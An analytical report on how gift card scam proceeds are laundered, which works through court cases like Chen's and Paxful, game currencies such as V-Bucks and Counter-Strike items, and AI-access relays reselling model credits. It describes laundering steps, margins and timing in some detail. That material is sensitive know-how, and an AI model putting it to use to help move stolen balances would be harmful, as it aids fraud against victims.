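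Gift cards remain important to scammers who want a few thousand dollars from someone who does not use cryptocurrency. People aged 60 and over reported losing $124 million through gift cards in 2024, 58 percent of the total for all ages. Their real share is probably higher, because more than half of all fraud reports do not include the victim's age.

### What is missing from the figures?

Most victims never report the fraud to the authorities. In surveys that the FTC cites, only 4.8 percent of people who had experienced mass-market fraud said they had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. Another study compared customer records from nine FTC cases with the reports in Consumer Sentinel. It found that 2 percent of victims had filed a report in cases with average losses below $1,000, and 6.7 percent in cases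 with higher average losses.

The FTC used these two rates to estimate the true cost of fraud in 2024. It assumed that Consumer Sentinel captured 2 percent of the money lost in amounts below $1,000 and 6.7 percent of the rest, for a total of $195.9 billion. But none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, and losses of that size account for 93 percent of the reported money. When the agency instead assumed that victims had reported every loss of that size, its estimate fell to $31.3 billion. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) reports that the FTC's estimates for people over 60 in 2025 still range widely, from $13.5 billion to $119.5 billion, against $3 billion in reported losses.

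Applying the 6.7 percent rate to gift and reload cards would raise the reported $212 million to about $3.2 billion. This figure is rough because the rate comes from so few cases and may not hold for people who paid by gift card. The dispute over very large losses matters less here than it does for bank transfers, because many gift card losses are probably below $10,000, and even in its lower estimate the FTC assumes that few victims report losses that small.

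Even if every scam were reported, the totals would leave out most drained cards and purchases made with stolen accounts. The buyer of a drained card may blame a faulty activation, and the recipient may be too embarrassed to tell the giver that the card was empty. When a thief uses a stolen credit card, the account holder may report identity theft, which the FTC counts separately from fraud. In 2024, the FTC received 449,032 reports that someone had misused a person's information on an existing credit card or to apply for a new one. The data book does not record how many of those cases involved gift card purchases.

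## How are card balances laundered, and what does it cost?

After a scammer gets a gift card number from a victim, the issuer can still freeze the balance. For the scammer to profit, someone must spend the card before that happens, and then someone must buy whatever it was spent on. Several US prosecutions have revealed how criminals arrange this, and the evidence in one includes prices.

### The Chen case

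In February 2020, a man claiming to work for the FBI called Christy Browne, a retired teacher in upstate New York. He told her that drug traffickers were using her Social Security number and that the FBI needed money to catch them. At 3:15 pm she bought four $500 Walmart gift cards, then texted him photos of the numbers and PINs. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reconstructed the rest of the afternoon from court testimony and exhibits.

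The fraudsters sold the numbers to Qinbin Chen, a Chinese national living in Virginia. At 5:47 pm Chen forwarded them to Jin Hong, who was waiting near a Walmart in Sterling, Virginia. By 5:55 Hong had spent Browne's balance on gift cards there for Apple, Google Play and other brands. He sent the new numbers to Chen, who sold them to a buyer in China. Browne had no way to get her $2,000 back.

The exchange moved the money from Walmart's own ledger, where Walmart could have frozen it, to the ledgers of several other companies, where Walmart could not trace it. It also replaced a card that is useful mainly to American shoppers with cards that people abroad want.

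The whole sequence took two hours and forty minutes, and Chen forwarded the numbers eight minutes before the end. Browne therefore had a couple of hours to call Walmart, which might have saved some of the money. The man on the phone had told her that the local police considered her a suspect and that she must not contact them, which made her less likely to ask anyone for help.

Chen worked with gift cards from 2016 until his arrest in 2021. The Justice Department says he oversaw the laundering of about $7 million, taken from hundreds of victims. ProPublica, which analysed court records, called it the largest gift card laundering scheme US authorities had ever prosecuted. The Washington television station WUSA9 reported that Chen deceived the victims himself, but according to the trial evidence ProPublica describes, he bought the card numbers from contacts in China.

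Chen's lawyer argued that Chen ran a legitimate gift card business and that the government had not shown he knew where the cards came from. Reselling a gift card is not in itself a crime, so prosecutors had to prove what Chen knew. They had messages from his phone, including one telling an associate that buying the cards carried "the risk of being arrested". In September 2023 a jury convicted him on all eight charges after deliberating for less than three hours. He faced between two and 20 years in prison.

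### What a $100 card was worth to each of them

According to ProPublica, Chen might pay only $70 for the number of a $100 Walmart card. Hong used the $100 balance to buy a $100 Apple card and earned a 3 percent commission, or $3. Chen would then have spent $73 on a card he could sell for close to $100.

ProPublica does not give an exact resale price, and Chen's profit depends heavily on it.

| Resale price of the $100 card | Chen's margin | Margin on Browne's $2,000 | Share of cards he could lose and still break even |
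|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $27 | $540 | 28% |
| $95 | $22 | $440 | 24% |
| $90 | $17 | $340 | 20% |
| $80 | $7 | $140 | 9% |

The last column allows for cards that Walmart froze, or that somebody else spent, before Hong reached the till. Suppose Chen paid $70 for every card but owed commission only on those that worked. If *f* is the share that failed and *R* is the resale price, he broke even when (1 − *f*) × (*R* − 3) = 70. At a resale price of $95, he could lose almost a quarter of his cards and still break even, ignoring petrol and other expenses.

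At that price, Browne's $2,000 would have split into $1,400 for the people who deceived her, $60 for Hong, $440 for Chen and a saving of $100 for the buyer in China. The scammers would have given up 30 percent, less than half the 65 percent that Roblox creators gave up in 2024 when they cashed out through the company's official channel. Little of that loss reflects a defect in the card, because the final buyer would have paid nearly full price. Most of it would have gone to Chen for organising the exchange and taking the risk.

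Chen's real profit may have been less than $22 on every $100. At that rate he would have earned about $1.5 million on $7 million of cards, but his two bank accounts held about $583,000 when police arrested him. He could have spent the difference over five years or kept it elsewhere. However, he also complained in 2021 that more and more people were reselling cards in China and reducing his profits, and he and his team had begun to meet rival crews at the self-checkout tills.

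### Runners

People like Hong are known as runners. Chen recruited them through advertisements, including some on the Chinese messaging app WeChat, and told Hong he could make $300 on a day when he exchanged $10,000 of cards. Hong worked five days a week, from eleven to six, for six months. At his top rate of $10,000 a day, $7 million of cards would have taken one person 700 days. He later pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, agreed to cooperate with the government and testified at Chen's trial.

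Another runner, Jun Wang, did much the same job in Florida. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Found Guilty of Money Laundering Conspiracy*, he redeemed $2,285,039.81 of victims' gift cards between June 2019 and June 2021. Co-conspirators overseas sent him the card details, which he used to buy other gift cards at Walmart and Sam's Club, often within hours of the victim's purchase and sometimes within minutes. He never dealt with the victims. He said "The only loser is the lady" about one elderly woman in a conversation that an FBI agent secretly recorded.

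A federal judge found Wang guilty in February 2026. McClallen (2026) reports in *Chinese National Sentenced to 70 Months* that his punishment includes 70 months in prison and forfeiture of the full $2.285 million. The prosecutors' announcements do not include Wang's pay. If he earned the same 3 percent as Hong, he made about $69,000 from two years of driving between shops and was ordered to forfeit about 33 times that.

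The judge also ordered him to pay $275,634.27 to identified victims, 12 percent of what he redeemed. Some victims may have got refunds or never come forward, but the gap suggests that investigators could not trace most of the money to particular victims, even though they knew the exact total.

Runners in card draining can earn even less. Donghui Liao, the man arrested in Ocala, told police that an employer he had found online paid him 30 cents for each card he put back on a shelf, ProPublica reports. At that rate, he would have earned about $1,800 for the 6,032 stolen cards in his vehicle.

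### Why does anyone want the cards?

Chen could resell at close to face value because his customers wanted Apple and Google Play cards. Many gamers in China buy game credit in American app stores but have no US credit card, so they pay with US gift cards. ProPublica quotes a post on a Chinese message board that describes gift card trading as a source of "long-term, stable profits".

The demand extends well beyond China. In November 2018 The Intercept profiled an American trader, under the name Eric, who sold cards for iTunes, PlayStation and Steam to customers in Brazil, Pakistan and elsewhere. Some preferred particular denominations because these were easier to resell on the street.

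A gamer who wants $100 of Apple credit doesn't mind that the card can be spent only with Apple, so he will pay nearly $100 for it. The seller gets ordinary money for a closed-loop balance that the issuer never offered to cash out. Retailers assured FinCEN that holders could not turn store cards into cash, and that may still be roughly true of a card that buys only American groceries. But once a shop lets customers pay for one brand's card with another's, the less useful card is worth about as much as the most sought-after card the shop sells.

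The sale also moves value between countries without an international payment. Browne's dollars stayed in the United States, with the companies whose cards Hong bought. The buyer in China could pay Chen's contacts there, so only the card numbers had to cross the border.

### Project Red Hook and the electronics trade

Electronics exporters are the other main source of demand. A phone bought with a stolen balance sells for as much abroad as one bought with cash, so an exporter can pay for card numbers and recover the money by selling the phone.

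Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), part of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), began to prioritise gift card fraud in late 2023. It named its task force Project Red Hook, after the suspects' links to China and the J-shaped hooks that hold cards in shops. ICE's *HSI investigation leads to guilty pleas for Chinese nationals* (2025) outlines the export route. Criminal groups in China obtain card data by hacking US companies and by running romance scams and scams against older people. They send the data to small cells in the United States, whose members buy electronics, mostly Apple products, and collect them in warehouses. The goods then go to China, Hong Kong or Southeast Asia.

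The cells prefer states without a sales tax, such as New Hampshire. The saving matters because their margins are modest. Where the tax is 6 percent, a $1,000 phone uses up $1,060 of balance. Three members of a New Hampshire cell pleaded guilty in January 2025. ICE held Mengying Jiang responsible for $3 million of fraudulent cards, Naxin Wu for $1.4 million and Mingdong Chen for $400,000. Jiang and Wu had bought cards below face value, used some themselves and passed others on. Judges gave the three between two and five years in prison, with the longest sentence going to Jiang, according to Roberson (2025), in *Two Chinese nationals living in Nashua sentenced*.

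In a newer New Hampshire case that has not reached trial, a federal grand jury indicted Jinbin Ren, a Chinese national living in Massachusetts, in July 2026 for conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Indicted for Role in Gift Card Fraud Conspiracy* says the indictment alleges that he and others acquired gift cards stolen through scams, hacking and theft. They allegedly used the cards to buy electronics, which they shipped to Ren's warehouse in Salem, New Hampshire, and then to China, and paid one another in cryptocurrency. The IRS's *Chinese national indicted for role in gift card fraud conspiracy* (2026) puts the cards' alleged value at millions of dollars. Ren is presumed innocent.

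Adam Parks, the HSI agent who leads Red Hook, gave ProPublica the same range for card-draining losses in 2024 as ICE, from hundreds of millions of dollars into the billions. Police across the country had arrested about 100 people for card draining in 18 months, and Parks thought another 1,000 might be involved, mostly as runners. By October 2025, Red Hook had uncovered more than $1 billion of fraud over two years, according to PYMNTS's *Gift Cards Provide ‘Perfect Exit’ for Criminal Syndicates*, which summarises a Bloomberg report.

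It is unclear how reliable these figures are. The $1 billion covers all fraud with stolen card data and digital wallets, not only card draining, and neither article explains who did the counting or what they included. Court documents in the New Hampshire case are more specific. According to the IRS, they state that criminal groups in China had acquired well over $100 million in gift cards. A loss prevention officer at Target told a Florida sheriff's office that draining had cost the chain's customers $300 million. If he was right, a national total in the hundreds of millions is easy to believe. A total in the billions is possible but would need better evidence than an investigator's estimate.

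Parks called trade with China "the perfect exit". So many phones and laptops already move between the two countries that a few more pallets attract little attention. Exporting is slower and bulkier than Chen's method, because the goods need storage and freight and sit in one place while a consignment builds up. According to the Justice Department, investigators traced electronics in Ren's warehouse to cards taken from victims in several states.

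### Trading cards for cryptocurrency

Someone with a card number can also sell it online for cryptocurrency. The best-documented marketplace for this was Paxful, a US-founded platform where users traded directly with one another and could pay by hundreds of methods. iTunes and Amazon gift cards were the most popular methods from May 2015 to December 2019, according to Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Imposes $3.5 Million Civil Penalty Against Paxful for BSA Violations* (2026).

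Eric, the trader in The Intercept's profile, used Paxful. In one 2018 deal, a customer who was apparently in Kenya offered him a $400 Walmart card for bitcoin. Eric charged a markup of 28 percent, so the customer would have received bitcoin worth about $313. Eric exchanged the Walmart card for PlayStation and Steam cards, which he sold for bitcoin at a markup of 25 percent.

The Intercept puts his profit at $12, or 3 percent of $400. That is correct if both percentages are shares of the card's value, but he made $7.50 if they are markups on the bitcoin, as the article describes them elsewhere. The customer gave up 28 percent of the card's value on the first reading and 22 percent on the second. A couple of years earlier, when fewer people traded, Eric could sell $300 of bitcoin for $600 in cards, a 50 percent discount.

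The 2018 discount is close to the 30 percent on Chen's cards, even though Chen's had come from fraud and nothing in the article suggests that the Kenyan customer's had. One explanation is that traders on such a market assumed that any card might be stolen or already spent. Eric released the bitcoin only after he had used up the card, in case the customer emptied it first. Honest sellers would then have got a worse price because of the dishonest ones. Two deals are far too few to establish this, and ProPublica's $70 is an example rather than an average.

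Chen's cards sold for almost their full face value, while Eric's PlayStation and Steam cards sold for bitcoin worth only 75 to 80 percent of theirs. Perhaps buyers in China paid more, or Eric's customers were dealers who needed to resell at a profit. If Chen had received only $80 for a $100 card, he would have made a profit of $7.

### What happened to Paxful?

Paxful registered with FinCEN in July 2015, so it seems to have understood that exchanging cards for cryptocurrency made it a money transmitter. It then let the registration lapse and operated unregistered for 974 days. It had no anti-money-laundering programme until February 2019, and that programme required identity checks only for users whose activity exceeded $1,500. It reported no suspicious transactions before November 2019.

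Paxful advertised that it did not require customers to identify themselves, and it showed outsiders compliance policies that it did not enforce, according to the IRS's *Virtual asset trading platform sentenced for violating the travel act* (2026). Between January 2017 and September 2019 it handled more than 26.7 million trades worth nearly $3 billion and collected $29.7 million in revenue, about 1 percent of that value. The average trade was around $112, which fits on a single gift card.

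FinCEN found that Paxful had facilitated more than $500 million in suspicious activity, including transactions with Iran and North Korea and with Backpage, a website that advertised prostitution. The published summaries do not show how much of that sum involved gift cards, or what share of the cards on the platform came from scams. Many users probably had ordinary reasons for using Paxful, such as living in a country where it was hard to buy bitcoin through a bank.

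According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), Paxful closed in November 2025 and pleaded guilty to three conspiracy charges the next month. It agreed that the appropriate criminal penalty was $112.5 million, but the Justice Department concluded that Paxful could afford only $4 million, and a court imposed that amount in February 2026. FinCEN added a civil penalty of $3.5 million but credited $1.75 million that Paxful was paying to the Justice Department, according to RegReport's *FinCEN says virtual currency trading platform facilitated suspicious activity* (2025). Even without the credit, the two penalties come to about a quarter of the revenue from those 32 months. Artur Schaback, a co-founder and former chief technology officer, had pleaded guilty in July 2024 to conspiring to run the business without an effective anti-money-laundering programme.

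This is a weak deterrent, because the platform ran for a decade and the worst of its conduct was more than six years old by the time of the plea. FinCEN also used the announcement to remind financial institutions that their duty to report suspicious activity covers prepaid access, so a similar exchange cannot ignore a dubious trade just because the customer paid with an exempt card.

### Where the schemes were vulnerable

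Launderers spend card balances quickly, before the victim can act, but this makes them easier for the issuer to spot. An ordinary recipient might keep a gift card for weeks, and few people use one to buy another a thousand miles away on the same afternoon. Walmart built a system that looks for this kind of pattern and freezes the card. In 2022 the company gave the Secret Service about $4 million that it had frozen on cards loaded in July 2017. ProPublica found that the system still caught only a small fraction of the fraud. In a similar Los Angeles case, the Justice Department said the defendants spent victims' cards too quickly for Target to recover the value.

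The schemes were also vulnerable because they relied on people. Chen needed someone to make purchases at a till, and the man who did so had a phone full of messages and later became a government witness. Six of Chen's associates had pleaded guilty before his trial began. The export cells also needed people, and warehouses that investigators could search. Software already does part of the work. New Hampshire police found a program in one suspect's apartment that appeared to be checking gift card numbers in real time. But in the cases against Chen, Wang and the New Hampshire cell, a person still had to go out and spend the money.

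That may reflect who gets caught more than how laundering usually works. A runner in an American shop passes cameras and staff, and police can arrest him, while someone who redeems codes online from another country may never appear in a US court record. Red Hook targeted Chinese organised crime, so the nationality of its defendants partly reflects where agents were looking. Even the $7 million in the Chen case equals less than 3 percent of what people reported spending on gift cards for scammers from 2018 to 2020.

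The prices are also old. Chen and Wang both relied on buying one gift card with another at Walmart. The company allowed this until 2022, four years after it promised two state attorneys general that it would restrict the practice. Launderers may have turned to electronics in the later cases in response, or investigators may only have turned their attention to warehouses. Prosecutors say the New Hampshire cell bought its cards at a discount, but the published accounts do not give the size of the discount, so it is unclear whether laundering a card now costs more than it did when Chen was paying $70.

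## Can game currencies and platform credits work as money outside their platforms?

The gamers who bought Chen's Apple and Google Play cards wanted credit to spend in games, so few of them needed to turn it back into money. Anyone who wants to use game credit as money needs other people to accept it. That depends on whether players can transfer value to each other and whether someone will exchange it for ordinary money.

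Games handle conversion to money in three main ways. Fortnite players buy V-Bucks and spend them inside the game, but have no official way to turn them back into money. Counter-Strike players can trade virtual weapons with each other, and unofficial websites buy and sell the weapons for money. Second Life residents can sell Linden Dollars for US dollars on the operator's own exchange. Some games let players cash out, but most do not, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB report on banking in video games and virtual worlds* (2024).

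### V-Bucks and their exception

Epic Games (2026) prohibits Fortnite players from converting V-Bucks, the game's currency, into money or goods outside the game. Players also may not sell, trade or give away their accounts. Epic can limit how many V-Bucks a player buys or holds, and a player whose account closes loses the balance. Epic also bans software that automates play, so an AI agent that earned V-Bucks by playing would break the terms.

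The currency is not quite one-way for people who build their own Fortnite "islands", or game worlds. Under Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Terms*, they can take their earnings in V-Bucks or in money. Epic works out a dollar value for sales of developers' items each month:

value of one V-Buck = (players' spending on V-Bucks − platform and store fees) ÷ V-Bucks spent

Suppose players paid $10 million for V-Bucks in a month, $2 million went to fees, and players spent a billion V-Bucks. Each V-Buck would be worth 0.8 cents, and a developer whose items brought in 100,000 V-Bucks would have earned about $800. The developer can get V-Bucks without any paperwork, but must provide a tax form and bank details to be paid in money. Epic generally pays out only amounts over $100.

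Epic forbids developers from buying V-Bucks and spending them on their own content, except as needed for testing. Without that rule, anybody could use the programme to turn V-Bucks into money, including V-Bucks bought with a stolen credit card.

In January 2019 The Independent, working with the security firm Sixgill, reported that criminals were buying V-Bucks with stolen card details and selling them to players at a discount. Players cannot send V-Bucks to each other, so such a sale generally has to involve a whole account, a code or a purchase on the buyer's behalf. The buyer takes a risk, because Epic can correct a balance or block an account if it suspects fraud. The report is good evidence that the trade existed, but not of its size.

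### Counter-Strike keys

Counter-Strike players open virtual crates with keys, which Valve sells for money. Until October 2019, players could trade or resell newly bought keys. WIN.gg's *CSGO key update likely to shake up the entire Steam economy* describes keys as the most liquid asset on Steam and "something of a currency". Keys were interchangeable, many players wanted them, and anyone could look up Valve's price for a new one. Knives and guns are harder to price because their value varies with design and condition.

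Players could sell CS:GO keys for money or cryptocurrency, as Mic's *How games like 'Fortnite' and 'Counter-Strike' are used to launder money* explains. In late October 2019, Valve announced that worldwide fraud networks had begun using keys to cash out. It wrote that "nearly all" keys bought and then traded or sold were "believed to be fraud-sourced", according to bit-tech's *Valve blocks CS:GO key resale*. From then on, newly bought keys had to stay in the buyer's account, but players could still trade the keys they already owned.

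Valve was in a good position to judge, since it ran both the shop and the market. The change also meant giving up sales to legitimate traders, which suggests that Valve took the problem seriously. But the company offered no further information, according to Engadget's *Fraud forces Valve to kill ‘CS:GO’ loot box key trading* (2019). It did not give the number of keys or their dollar total, or explain how it recognised fraud. "Nearly all" also refers only to keys that were traded, not to those that players bought to open crates themselves.

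The new rule removed the most uniform item from the market but left players free to trade many others. It is unclear whether fraud fell or moved to those other items.

### Thefts from players

Game items can be valuable enough to steal. When the CFPB published its report in April 2024, the largest reported sale of a "skin", a decorative finish for a virtual weapon or character, was for $500,000. Later that year a virtual gun sold for more than $1 million. The CFPB found that thieves use phishing or stolen passwords to get into players' accounts, then sell the currency or items outside the game. Victims told the agency they got little help from game companies, which generally deny any duty to compensate them.

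These findings rest partly on consumer complaints, which show how the thefts happen but not how common they are. The CFPB also estimated that Americans spent nearly $57 billion on gaming in 2023, but that figure includes hardware and ordinary games, so it does not measure how much value players hold or trade.

Chopra, the agency's director at the time, argued in *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra on Risks to Consumers* that game currencies had become more than gift cards, because players can use them to buy goods, trade those goods with each other and convert the currency back into money "through various means". This is true of Linden Dollars, but an ordinary V-Bucks player has to break the rules to trade goods or convert the currency back into money.

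### When does a game currency become money transmission?

FinCEN's rules on money transmission can apply to a game currency even if nobody outside the game accepts it. Guidance from FinCEN (2013) covers "convertible" virtual currency, meaning one that either has an equivalent value in real currency or acts as a substitute for it. The agency sorts the people involved by what they do:

- A user obtains the currency to buy goods or services, and has no duties under these rules.
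- An exchanger is in business to swap the currency for money or for another virtual currency.
- An administrator is in business to issue the currency and has the authority to redeem it, which FinCEN defines as withdrawing it from circulation.

Exchangers and administrators are money transmitters if they accept and transmit the currency, or buy or sell it, unless an exemption applies. If a currency has a central operator, FinCEN treats the operator as a money transmitter to the extent that it lets value move from one person or place to another.

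Linden Dollars can be used to transfer real money between users. *IP and Business*, an older article from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, gives a rate of about 270 to the US dollar. At that rate, Ana could buy 27,000 Linden Dollars for $100 and pay them to Ben for a virtual house. Ben could then sell them and withdraw the money. Ignoring fees, $100 would have moved from Ana to Ben, just as if she had used a money transfer company. The house sale might be genuine or just a pretext for the payment.

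If Ben could spend his balance only in Second Life, the operator would look more like a shop. Under the guidance, a currency can be regulated even if users can't cash it out, but an official way to do so gives it an obvious equivalent value in dollars. Cashing out also completes the transfer between Ana and Ben.

The operator of a convertible currency cannot fall back on the $2,000 exemption for store cards, because FinCEN limits prepaid access to real currencies.

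It is less clear how the guidance applies to V-Bucks. They have a dollar price, which might count as an equivalent value on a broad reading. Epic's best argument is probably that players cannot send V-Bucks to each other or cash them in. Its statement that they are "not the same as cash" would carry less weight, because FinCEN's May 2019 guidance is based on what a business does rather than what it calls itself. That guidance applied existing rules to common virtual currency businesses without adding new duties, and CryptoSlate's *FinCEN 2019 Convertible Virtual Currency Guidance* lists it as still active.

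Other exemptions for game currency are narrow too. They generally don't cover currencies that players can cash out or exchange between games, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Highlights Financial, Privacy Risks of Consumer Transactions on Gaming Platforms* (2024).

### How Second Life got a licensed exit

In 2007 Linden Lab, which runs Second Life, operated the LindeX, an exchange for Linden Dollars, but its terms stated that the company itself would not redeem them. MIT Technology Review (2007) wrote that the company seemed confused about whether Linden Dollars were real money. A resident who cashed out was selling to another resident, but for the seller, a reliable official exchange is nearly as good as an issuer that buys the currency back.

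Linden Lab later moved the payments side into Tilia, its licensed money transmitter. US states issue their own licences on top of federal registration, and Tilia obtained them in 48 states. This took about seven years of regulatory work with Linden Lab's support, according to Vixio's *Thunes To Acquire Tilia, Payments Licences In 48 US States*. The time and expense may be one reason so many publishers ban cashing out instead.

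Linden Lab has since sold Tilia to Thunes, a Singapore-based payments company. modemworld.me's *LL competes Tilia sale to Thunes* (2025) gave 4 June 2025 as the completion date, and Linden Lab has confirmed that the sale went through. Thunes now runs the payout system, with the same identity checks and tax forms as before.

### One rule change and $1.75 billion

On the evening of 22 October 2025, Valve added a new way for Counter-Strike players to get knives and gloves, the game's rarest items. Until then, they had come almost exclusively from opening crates, at very long odds, according to Esports Legal News' *CS2 collapse no one saw coming* (2025). After the update, players could exchange five items from the second-rarest tier, called Covert, for a knife or a pair of gloves, according to the update notes quoted by Dust2.us (2025).

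Prices changed immediately after the game update. Hypebeast's *$2 Billion USD Wiped From ‘Counter-Strike 2’ Market Due to Game Update* (2025) reported that a standard Flip Knife fell from just under $600 to about $275. One Covert pistol skin rose from about $12 to more than $85.

Before the update, five of those pistol skins cost about $60. Even basic knives had sold for far more than most weapon skins, so traders had good reason to buy Covert items and turn them into knives, although they could not choose which knife they received. This raised the price of Covert items and lowered the price of knives. The five skins soon cost about $425.

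The total loss is harder to establish. Most published figures come from one analytics company, Pricempire, so they are not independent. D'Anastasio (2025), in *Market for 'Counter-Strike' Items Falls $1.75 Billion Overnight*, reported a 25 percent fall. Dust2.us' *CS2 skins market craters $1.7 billion after October 22nd update* gives almost the same dollar loss but puts the fall at nearly 30 percent.

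The higher percentage fits better with the peak of $6.08 billion in Tom's Hardware's *Ludicrous $6 billion Counter-Strike 2 skins market crashes, loses $3 billion overnight* (2025), because $1.75 billion is 29 percent of that. Tom's Hardware also gives a low of $3.08 billion, 49 percent below the peak. Hypebeast put the market at just under $4 billion. The figures probably differ because the market was volatile and the reports measured it at different times. About $1.75 billion is a reasonable estimate of the loss on the first night, and $3 billion of the loss at the lowest point.

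Even these figures are estimates that value every item at current prices, and nobody could have sold them all at those prices. ScreenHub's *How a Counter-Strike 2 update tanked its real-world economy* also warns that the market's true value is hard to establish. Individual item prices are better evidence of what a typical owner lost or gained.

Inven Global's guest article *The Knife Economy After the Crash* (2026) found that the cheapest knives still cost only a fraction of what comparable knives had cost before the update.

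Players kept their knives, which still worked in the game, but the high price had depended on scarcity, which Valve controlled. Even the largest trading sites seem to have had no warning, according to *CS2 Skin Market Crash* (2025), and five days later Valve had published no explanation beyond the update notes. Players have little basis for a complaint because Valve in effect owns the items and can change or remove them. Esports Legal News asks whether companies like Valve should have to disclose economic risks before an update. That would help ordinary players, but it would also make the selling start earlier.

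### Epic's price rise

An issuer's decision can also help people who already hold a balance. In March 2026 Epic cut its $8.99 pack from 1,000 V-Bucks to 800, according to GamesMarket's *Epic Games raises prices for V-Bucks* (2026). This made each V-Buck 25 percent more expensive. The $89.99 pack went from 13,500 V-Bucks to 12,500, an increase of 8 percent per V-Buck. Epic blamed the rising cost of running Fortnite.

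At the same time, Epic lowered the price of its Battle Pass, which lets players unlock rewards, from 1,000 V-Bucks to 800. Someone who already had 1,000 could buy the pass and keep 200. Gift cards that Epic had already printed kept their original amounts, according to Nintendo Wire.

Players who earned V-Bucks by playing did worse. Completing a pass had earned them up to 1,500 V-Bucks, a profit of 500, but after the change it returned only the purchase price. Epic Games' *V-Bucks Card Terms & Conditions* allow the company to go further and change or discontinue the currency without notice or liability.

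### How good are they as money?

People normally use money to quote prices (a unit of account), pay each other (a means of exchange) and save for later (a store of value). None of these currencies works well for all three outside its own platform.

| | Unit of account | Means of exchange | Store of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Bucks | Good inside Fortnite | Purchases from Epic and Fortnite developers only | Poor, because players have no official way to cash out and Epic can end a balance |
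| Counter-Strike items | Poor; traders usually quote prices in ordinary money | Possible between players, but nobody can split a knife to make change | Risky; some owners lost half their value within days |
| Linden Dollars | Good inside Second Life | Good between residents | Fair while the exchange operates and the rate holds |

Linden Dollars work best as money of the three, but mostly inside Second Life. Elsewhere, people want the US dollars that a resident can exchange them for. Counter-Strike items are more useful outside the official system because unofficial sites trade them for money and cryptocurrency, but their value still depends on players wanting them in the game.

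The longer someone held an item, the more of Valve's decisions they were exposed to. Keys would therefore have been a poor place to keep savings, but they could be useful for moving stolen money, because a fraudster who bought and sold them the same day was exposed to very few of those decisions.

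## Are cloud and AI credits becoming a currency?

There is little sign of anyone accepting AI credits as payment for other things. People do trade access to AI models, at steep discounts and usually against the providers' terms, but the buyers want to use the models themselves. Credits ought to be a better candidate for money than game items such as Counter-Strike knives, which keep their price only while players want them, because credits buy work that firms already pay for, such as writing software or translating manuals.

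### How people get credits

AI and cloud companies sell credits and also give some away. New accounts may come with a few dollars of credit for a free trial, and cloud providers grant larger amounts to start-ups, hoping to keep them as paying customers.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, gives start-ups credits through a programme called AWS Activate. Start-ups can spend the credits on AWS services such as servers. They may not sell, license, rent or transfer them, even to another AWS account, and AWS revokes the credits of anyone who does.

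There is still a legitimate way to turn these credits into money. The programme is meant to help start-ups build products, so a firm can presumably use its credits to run a transcription service and charge customers for it. Selling plain server time would be much closer to selling the credits themselves.

Subscriptions give the customer a renewing usage allowance instead of a dollar balance. Anthropic also sells gift subscriptions to Claude, its family of AI models. The buyer gets a code to send to somebody else, so a gift subscription is meant to change hands once, much like an Amazon gift card.

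### Tokens cannot be saved up

AI companies usually charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a word or part of one. A model produces tokens only while it is running, so nobody can store unused capacity for later. A user can save an answer, but it won't help with a different question.

A credit is a claim on tokens that the provider has not yet produced. If a model costs $10 per million tokens, $100 of credit buys ten million tokens. The holder can keep the credit until it expires, but the provider can change the price in the meantime.

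Price changes have mostly favoured credit holders so far. *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) reports that the price of output as good as that of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, fell from about $60 per million tokens in early 2023 to less than $1.50 two years later. A $60 credit would have bought one million tokens at the start and more than 40 million at the end, though OpenAI's credits now expire after one year, so they could not be held that long. Xing expects demand to outgrow supply at some point, which would make prices swing in both directions.

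### Is a token a standard commodity?

Xing argues that tokens are becoming a commodity like electricity. Customers care about the quality and speed of the output, not which machine produced it. The whole industry quotes prices per million tokens, and by 2024 the market was worth more than $10 billion a year. Like tokens, electricity can't easily be stored, yet firms have traded electricity futures, contracts that fix a price in advance, since the 1990s.

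A futures contract needs a standard unit, and tokens from different models differ in quality. Xing therefore defines a standard token as one from a model that reaches set scores on three tests, including at least 86 percent on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. An index would then adjust each provider's price for the quality of its model:

adjusted price = listed price × (standard model's score ÷ this model's score)

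This adjustment looks far too small. If the score is a test percentage, a perfect model gets 100 against the standard model's 86, so its tokens are worth only 16 percent more under the formula. Buyers will pay several times as much for a model that can finish a job at which a cheaper one fails. Xing also reports that prices for models of equivalent ability can differ more than tenfold, and attributes this to brands, service quality and the effort of comparing providers. Price gaps that large would be hard to explain if tokens were a standard commodity.

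A token is also less standard than a kilowatt-hour. Models divide text into tokens differently, and one model may need several times as many as another for the same task. Xing's case is more convincing for routine work such as sorting emails, where many models are good enough and a customer can choose the cheapest.

Even a successful futures market would not turn tokens into money. Electricity has had futures for three decades without becoming a means of payment. Xing's contract would settle in cash rather than tokens. It would help firms hedge against price changes, and in Xing's simulations it cut the volatility of their costs by 62 to 78 percent. But those simulations rest on assumptions about how prices would behave in a market that does not yet exist.

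### Who sells AI access, and who buys it?

Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China, so many developers there use a relay. A relay is a service that resells access to AI models by passing customers' requests through accounts it controls. Qian (2026), a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described this market using public discussions and informal conversations with people who know it.

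The accounts come from specialist suppliers. Some collect free-trial credit, resell other people's unused allowances, exploit discounts meant for companies and universities, or split a $200 monthly subscription among several users. Others supply accounts paid for with stolen cards, though Qian could not establish how common this is.

Relay operators pool the accounts and replace the ones that providers ban. Their customers include software developers, professors, students, companies and smaller resellers. Most participants handle only one or two of these steps, so when Anthropic shuts down one operator, the suppliers and customers remain and another relay can soon take its place.

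Relay customers generally pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, China's main payment apps, so they fund their purchases through a regulated payment system. The AI company's credit never moves from one account to another. Instead, the customer gets a balance with the relay, which is a new claim recorded on a new private ledger.

The owner of that ledger is often anonymous. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 relays that academic researchers had used, 15 of them run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves. Four had closed by the time of writing, and a customer with money left on one of those would have had little chance of recovering it.

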